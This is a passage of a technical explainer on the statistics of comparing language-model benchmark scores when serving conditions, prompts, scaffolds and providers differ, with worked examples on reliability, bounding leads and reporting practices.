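Hardy and colleagues applied this formula to agent leaderboards, with scaffolds in place of conditions. Adding questions shrinks the last two terms but does not affect the unequal shifts. Suppose the unequal shifts have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluator has unlimited questions but only one condition. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability is 25 / (25 + 4), or 0.86. For leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, it is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. Testing those models under four conditions would raise it to 0.50.

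Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found an extreme case of a model ranking that depends on the prompts used to build the probe. The probes in this study read from a model's internal activations whether the model recognizes that it is in a test. Researchers build such a probe by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that do not. Noël wrote 36 pairs of these prompts and applied them to four Qwen2.5 models. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the probe's score. A ranking based on one pair had a reliability of 0.018, which would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test questions but to 0.541 with unlimited prompt pairs. The score rose with model size for some pairs and fell for others. Four models are few for such estimates, but the difference between adding questions and adding prompt pairs is very large.

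Noël also tried 12 ways of implementing the published method, which differed in details such as how they handled line endings and blank tokens. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

The sources of variance can be quite different for ordinary benchmarks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates the share of variance from each source for MMLU and for AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which judge models decide whether replies are safe.

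| Benchmark | Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions | 79.9% |
| | Questions that suit particular models | 10.5% |
| | Models | 6.7% |
| | Prompt wording, including its interactions | 2.7% |
| AILuminate | Judges | 43.8% |
| | Replies within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| | Replies that judges disagree about | 16.7% |
| | Judges' reactions to prompt wording | 12.4% |

These are shares of the variance in an average score, not in a ranking. The large share from MMLU's questions mostly cancels out when every model answers the same questions. The judges' share on AILuminate would also cancel out if each judge were equally strict with every model, but it would be a serious problem for two evaluators using different judges.

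Intervals that count only the variation between questions can be much too narrow. Messing found that in the safety test and a test of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also counted variation between judges and prompts. Adding questions makes this worse. If the choice of prompt typically moves a score by 2 points, an interval based on 10,000 questions will be narrow, but the score will still be off by about 2 points. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, 2026) likewise recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variance and estimate each question's difficulty.

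The method can also show where to spend a testing budget. For AILuminate, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A full design with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On the agent leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues estimated that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

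### Factor analysis of a leaderboard

Factor analysis estimates the underlying abilities that would explain why models that do well on some questions also do well on others. You can use it to test the levels of invariance directly by fitting the earlier linear model to the results from each condition and checking whether the loadings and intercepts match.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks. They compared six factor structures and preferred one with a strong general factor, which rises with model size, and a separate factor for each benchmark. None of the six fully explained how closely the questions were related, so two models with the same score on every benchmark can have different mixtures of abilities.

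They then ranked the models by the general factor alone. The overall order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top 1% remained in the top 10%. But only one of them stayed in the top 1%, so the order changed most at the top.

The researchers also attributed 43.1% of the variance in the leaderboard's scores to the benchmark, 8.6% to the contributor who submitted the model, 4.2% to the model's architecture and 1.9% to its "deployment". Deployment here means how the contributor trained or tuned the model, such as for chat, so the 1.9% doesn't show that serving conditions matter little.

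To use factor analysis for serving conditions, an evaluator would have to run hundreds of models under each one. Even then, the effective sample would be smaller than the number of models, because many models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or quantized versions of a few originals. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues warn that treating them as independent makes the results seem more precise than they are.

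## What can you do when conditions cannot be matched?

A paired test needs each model's results under both conditions, but evaluators often cannot get them. One model may be available only through a provider, or its developer may keep the weights secret. The options below run from the strongest, which removes most of the difference in conditions, to the weakest, in which the evaluator does not rank the models.

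### Host both models yourself

If both models' weights are public, the evaluator can run them on the same machines with the same engine, prompts and limits, each at its released precision. A paired test can measure any remaining effect of serving conditions that shifts one model's scores more than the other's.

This assumes that the evaluator's own setup serves both models well. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that degraded serving is a particular risk for evaluators who host models themselves. It recommends first running a small exploratory set and checking that the results are close to published scores. Ten governments and government bodies, including the US, the UK and the EU, issued this guidance jointly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

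That check reliably detects only large faults, because the guidance suggests two to five questions for the exploratory set. Suppose a sound copy answers 90% of questions correctly and a faulty one 70%. With five questions, the faulty copy will answer all of them correctly 17% of the time, and the sound copy will miss at least one 41% of the time. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 320 questions, even if the published score has no sampling error.

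The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST checked its serving setup for the open model GLM-5.2 by reproducing the developer's scores on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It ran the model in FP8 on its own cloud servers. But the model's GPQA score of 91.4% has a standard error of 2 points, so this check could miss a 3-point loss in accuracy.

Tuning the settings to each model also requires a separate set of questions, which leaves fewer for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final score. On GPQA Diamond that leaves 40 to 59 questions, so a score of 80% would have a margin of error of 10 to 12 percentage points.

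### Measure the shift and adjust for it

An evaluator who can run only a small sample of a test's questions on a reference deployment can run the whole test on an endpoint and adjust the score. The evaluator estimates the shift by comparing the two scores on the sample, then subtracts it from the endpoint's score on the whole test. Any error in the estimate carries over into the adjusted score. The method also assumes that the average shift is the same on the other questions, which is reasonable if the evaluator picked the sample at random from the same test.

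Applying a shift measured on one benchmark to another requires a further assumption about how the shift changes with difficulty. Suppose a model scores 40% on a hard test in its reference deployment and 36% on an endpoint. On an easier test, the evaluator has only the endpoint's score, 81%. Three plausible rules give three different estimates of the reference score.

| Rule | What it assumes | Estimate |
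|---|---|---|
| Add 4 points | The endpoint costs 4 questions in every 100 on any test | 85.0 |
| Divide by 0.9 | The endpoint loses a tenth of the right answers on any test | 90.0 |
| Add 0.17 to the log-odds | The endpoint makes every question harder by the same amount | 83.5 |

Artificial Analysis reports endpoint accuracy as a percentage of the reference score. Dividing an endpoint's score by that percentage is the right correction for faults that affect requests at random. An endpoint that returns nothing for one request in ten will lose a tenth of its score on easy and hard tests alike. Rounding errors lower the score less on an easy test, which has fewer questions that the model is unsure of, so a percentage measured on a harder test would overcorrect. Dividing an endpoint score of 95% by 0.9, for example, would give an impossible 105.6%.

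### Keep only the questions that behave alike

Psychometricians say that a test has partial invariance when some but not all of its questions work the same way in both groups. An evaluator can then base the comparison on those questions, and either drop the others or keep them and give each one a separate difficulty in each condition.

Both methods assume that the evaluator has identified the stable questions correctly. The evidence for choosing them has to come from other models or separate runs, not from which results changed in the comparison itself. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 105 results changed between the reference and the endpoint. Dropping those questions leaves 895, and the model scores 72.1% on them in both places, but the shift would be zero however bad the endpoint was.

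Dropping questions can also change what the test measures. Suppose a benchmark has 60 questions on facts and 40 on long calculations, and an endpoint affects 25 of the calculations. Dropping those 25 reduces the share of calculations from 40% of the test to 20%.

| | Facts | Calculations | Full test | Reduced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 72 | 76 |
| Model B | 70 | 80 | 74 | 72 |

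B leads by 2 points on the full test and trails by 4 on the reduced one, although neither model's ability has changed. Giving each remaining calculation question more weight would restore the original mix only if those 15 questions resemble the 25 that the evaluator dropped. They probably do not, because the evaluator kept them for behaving differently.

Dropping questions from a comparison is safest when the reason is known in advance. For example, if a provider's context window is too short for some of a test's documents, the evaluator can drop the questions about those documents for both models and limit the claim to shorter documents.

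### Run several conditions and count

An evaluator who doesn't know which serving condition is right can run every model under several and report how often the models rank in the same order. With two models and three engines, for example, the evaluator can report how many engines give each model the higher score.

| | Engine 1 | Engine 2 | Engine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74 | 72 | 69 |
| Model B | 70 | 71 | 68 |

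Model A scores higher than model B on all three engines when both models run on the same one. But if different evaluators tested the two models, each could have used any engine, and A leads in only seven of the nine possible pairings. Across those nine pairings, A's score minus B's ranges from −2 to +6 points. The range is more informative than the count because it shows how much the choice of engines can change the result.

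If A wins seven of nine comparisons, that doesn't mean it has a 78% probability of being better, because the evaluator chose the engines and they can share errors. Three engines that apply the same outdated chat template, for example, will agree and still be wrong. Counts also look reassuring when the models are far apart, as in the engine rankings described earlier. Pape and colleagues recommend that leaderboards, where feasible, test each model on both a reference implementation and a fast engine and publish the difference, which would show readers how much each model's score depends on the software.

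### Put bounds on the lead

An evaluator who hasn't measured the shifts precisely may still know roughly how large they could be. By the gap formula, the true gap equals the observed gap minus the difference between the two shifts. If A's observed lead over B is 4 points, its true lead is 4 points minus that difference.

| What the evaluator knows | Largest difference between the shifts | Possible true gap |
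|---|---|---|
| Each shift is within 3 points of zero | 6 | −2 to +10 |
| Each model lost between 0 and 3 points | 3 | +1 to +7 |
| Measurement shows that the shifts differ by at most 2 points | 2 | +2 to +6 |

In the first case the lead could be an artefact, because A may have gained 3 points while B lost 3. In the third case the lead holds even if each shift is large.

In the second case, knowing the direction of the shifts helps. Assuming that scores shift downward is fair for heavy compression but risky for endpoints in general, since some score above their references.

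Random error widens these bounds. If one model leads by 4 points with a margin of error of 2.5, and the shifts may differ by up to 2 points in either direction, the range for the lead is −0.5 to +8.5 points, so that model may not be ahead.

When the evaluator can't bound the effect of serving conditions, it still helps to state how much they would have to shift one model's score relative to the other's to reverse the order. Here, the shift would have to exceed 4 points. Readers can compare that with known effects, such as differences of under a point between well-configured engines on a long test, or the 13 points gpt-oss-120b once lost on Azure because of outdated software.

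### An open model against a closed one

Without a reference copy of a closed model, an evaluator cannot measure how much serving conditions shift its results. CAISI faced this problem when it compared GLM-5.2 with American models. It ran the open models on its own servers and reached the closed ones through services run by their developers or cloud companies. For the agent tests, it used a common scaffold and fixed token budgets.

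Bounding shows which results would hold despite the unmatched conditions. In the table below, the margin of error is 1.96 standard errors of the gap, treating the two scores as independent. The last column is the gap minus this margin, which is the largest unequal shift that would still leave GPT-5.5 with a lead no smaller than the margin of error.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap | Margin of error | Shift the lead can absorb |
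|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 | 10.2 | 26.1 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 2.8 | 16.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | None |

GPT-5.5 would still lead on the first two benchmarks despite almost any plausible difference in serving conditions. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified would disappear if such differences shifted the models' scores unequally by even half a point, and its lead on GPQA could be chance even if serving conditions were identical.

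The mathematics benchmarks are even weaker evidence of how the models rank. CAISI used a prompt supplied by GLM-5.2's developer and reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The five models score within 4 points of one another on each of the three benchmarks, so the effect of the prompt is larger than any gap between the models.

If a closed model's service can only lower its score, an evaluator can be more confident in a comparison the closed model wins, even when the size of its shift is unknown. Suppose the closed model leads by 4 points and the evaluator has measured the open model's shift as at most 1 point either way. The true lead is then at least 3 points, because correcting for the closed model's service could only raise its score. Now suppose the open model leads by 4 points instead. Its lead could disappear if the service has lowered the closed model's score by more than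 3 points.

This reasoning fails if the service adds something that raises the score. Jia found that several endpoints for 2026 models turn on retrieval or tools by default, and a model that can look up an answer may score higher than it would from its weights alone. The evaluator should therefore turn retrieval and tools off, or report that they were on.

Combining many benchmarks into one number still assumes invariance. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted a simple version of the logistic curve to 35 models, giving each question the same difficulty whichever model answers it and however that model is served. Any effect of the serving condition therefore becomes part of the model's estimated capability.

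On CAISI's scale, 400 points represent a tenfold change in the odds of success. An endpoint that lowers a 40% score to 36%, and makes all other questions harder by the same amount, would lower a model's estimate by about 30 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro has an estimate of 800, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini. A 30-point shift would barely affect the comparison with Opus 4.6, but it is more than half of the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI describes as similar.

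Safety comparisons need different conditions from capability comparisons. When CAISI tested the capabilities of GLM-5.2 and its rivals, it used versions of the closed models without the outer layer of safeguards that the public gets. When it tested safeguards, it turned that layer on for the closed models and added nothing to the open ones, because someone hosting an open model would get no such layer. CAISI warns that the open models' own APIs might give different results, especially on the safeguard tests.

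UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once its developer had released the weights. Waiting delays the result but lets the evaluator control how the model runs.

### Narrow the claim

If none of these methods supports a claim about the models, the evaluator can still compare the services. For example, they can replace "A scored 4 points higher than B" with "A, through its developer's service, scored 4 points higher than B, through this provider, in the last week of November 2026." To support this narrower claim, the evaluator needs enough questions to rule out chance but doesn't need to estimate either shift.

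Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about safety in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They want each claim to name the level at which the evaluator collected the evidence, such as a model's single responses or a whole deployed system. In a test of three leading models with four scaffolds, one scaffold asked the model to help users check its answers. It raised one model's score for such help to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged. A model's result with that scaffold is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves without it.

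A narrow claim goes out of date when the provider changes something, and readers tend to remember the ranking without its conditions. Jia deals with both problems by including the conditions in each entry. Retesting a model under a new serving condition adds a row to the table and keeps the old one.

### Decline to rank

When serving conditions could shift the two models' scores unequally by more than the lead, the evaluator can publish both scores without ranking the models. The evaluator can also leave out measurements that the data cannot support, as Jia does. One test asked Kimi K2.6 to date a set of economic figures, and on 256 of 258 dates the model used up its 16,384 tokens without answering. Jia marked the result as unmeasurable instead of estimating it from the other two dates.

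Even when one pair of models cannot be ranked, other pairs may still be rankable. If an evaluator decides that a gap must exceed 5 points to count, and three models score 80, 77 and 73, the first ranks above the third, but the second cannot be ranked against either. Sorting the models into tiers would hide this, so it is better to state which pairs can be ranked.

Refusing to rank the models doesn't help a company that must pick one by Friday. That company should instead use the narrow claim about the services it can buy.

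### What to report

Most of these methods work only if evaluators record how they ran each model. The table gives a reason to record each item and shows whether the International Network asks for it by name. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US center opened to public comment in January 2026.

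| Item | Why readers need it | Named in the Network's guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights revision | Developers can replace files, including chat templates, without renaming the model | Yes, as model version |
| Precision of the weights | Compression can reduce ability or refusals | Yes, if known |
| Precision of the cache | A provider can compress the cache alone | No |
| Engine and version | Engines have different defaults, and updates fix or add bugs | No |
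| Provider | The same weights can score a third lower at another company | Yes |
| Date | An endpoint can change overnight | No |
| Prompt and template | The same wording can suit one model and hurt another | Yes |
| Scaffold | It can reverse the order of models on agent tasks | Agents are outside its scope |
| Sampling and reasoning effort | A lost setting can look like a weaker model | Yes |
| Token and time limits | Tight limits penalize slow or wordy models | No |
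| Error policy | It decides whether the score describes the model or the service | No |
| Number of repeats | Readers need it to judge how much of a gap is noise | Yes |

The guidance also recommends that evaluators record all relevant settings, which could cover several of the items it doesn't name, but an evaluator who has never heard of cache compression won't think to list it. It has no advice on interpreting results, including what to conclude when two models ran under different conditions.

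Pape and colleagues ask for different details depending on how much the evaluator controls. Someone hosting a model should report the engine version, hardware and precision. Someone using a managed service should give the date and any identifier the service returns for its current setup. Someone using a router should record which provider answered each request and whether the router retried failures or switched providers.

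They also ask for the score on every question, which allows paired tests. Keeping the answers as well is better still, because they can help explain a score. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran published evaluations of three models and compared the results question by question. On one reasoning test, the official record listed a score of zero for a model called Pythia because all its recorded answers were empty. In their rerun, the model produced answers and got a few right.

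Artificial Analysis reports its reference deployments almost completely, including the commands that start the engine. However, it gives a weights revision for only three of the six models it lists, and a cache precision for only four.

### What evaluators actually report

Most published scores come with little information about how the model was served. Batzner and colleagues collected results for 22,235 models from leaderboards, papers and test software into one database. In 98% of the entries, the platform that served the model is missing or marked as unknown. A few very large sources dominate that figure, but even when each of the 31 source formats is weighted equally, only 27% of entries name the platform and 23% give the temperature or the output limit.

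The omissions make conflicting scores hard to explain. Two published MMLU scores for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model are 63.7 and 48.8. They differ because the testing software was different, which a reader could not have known from the scores alone.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed part of the same database, so its figures are not independent evidence. It set a very low standard, requiring only the temperature and output limit and, for agents, a few details of the scaffold and its limits. At least one of these was missing from 96.5% of results. The true share is probably lower, because some evaluators may have published the details in an appendix that the database did not capture.

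Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score. Where several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of the disagreements are due to chance.

Developers' own reports were the least complete. For the 180 combinations where both the developer and an outside evaluator had published a score, the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none. Anyone comparing two developers' announcements usually has to treat both shifts as unknown.
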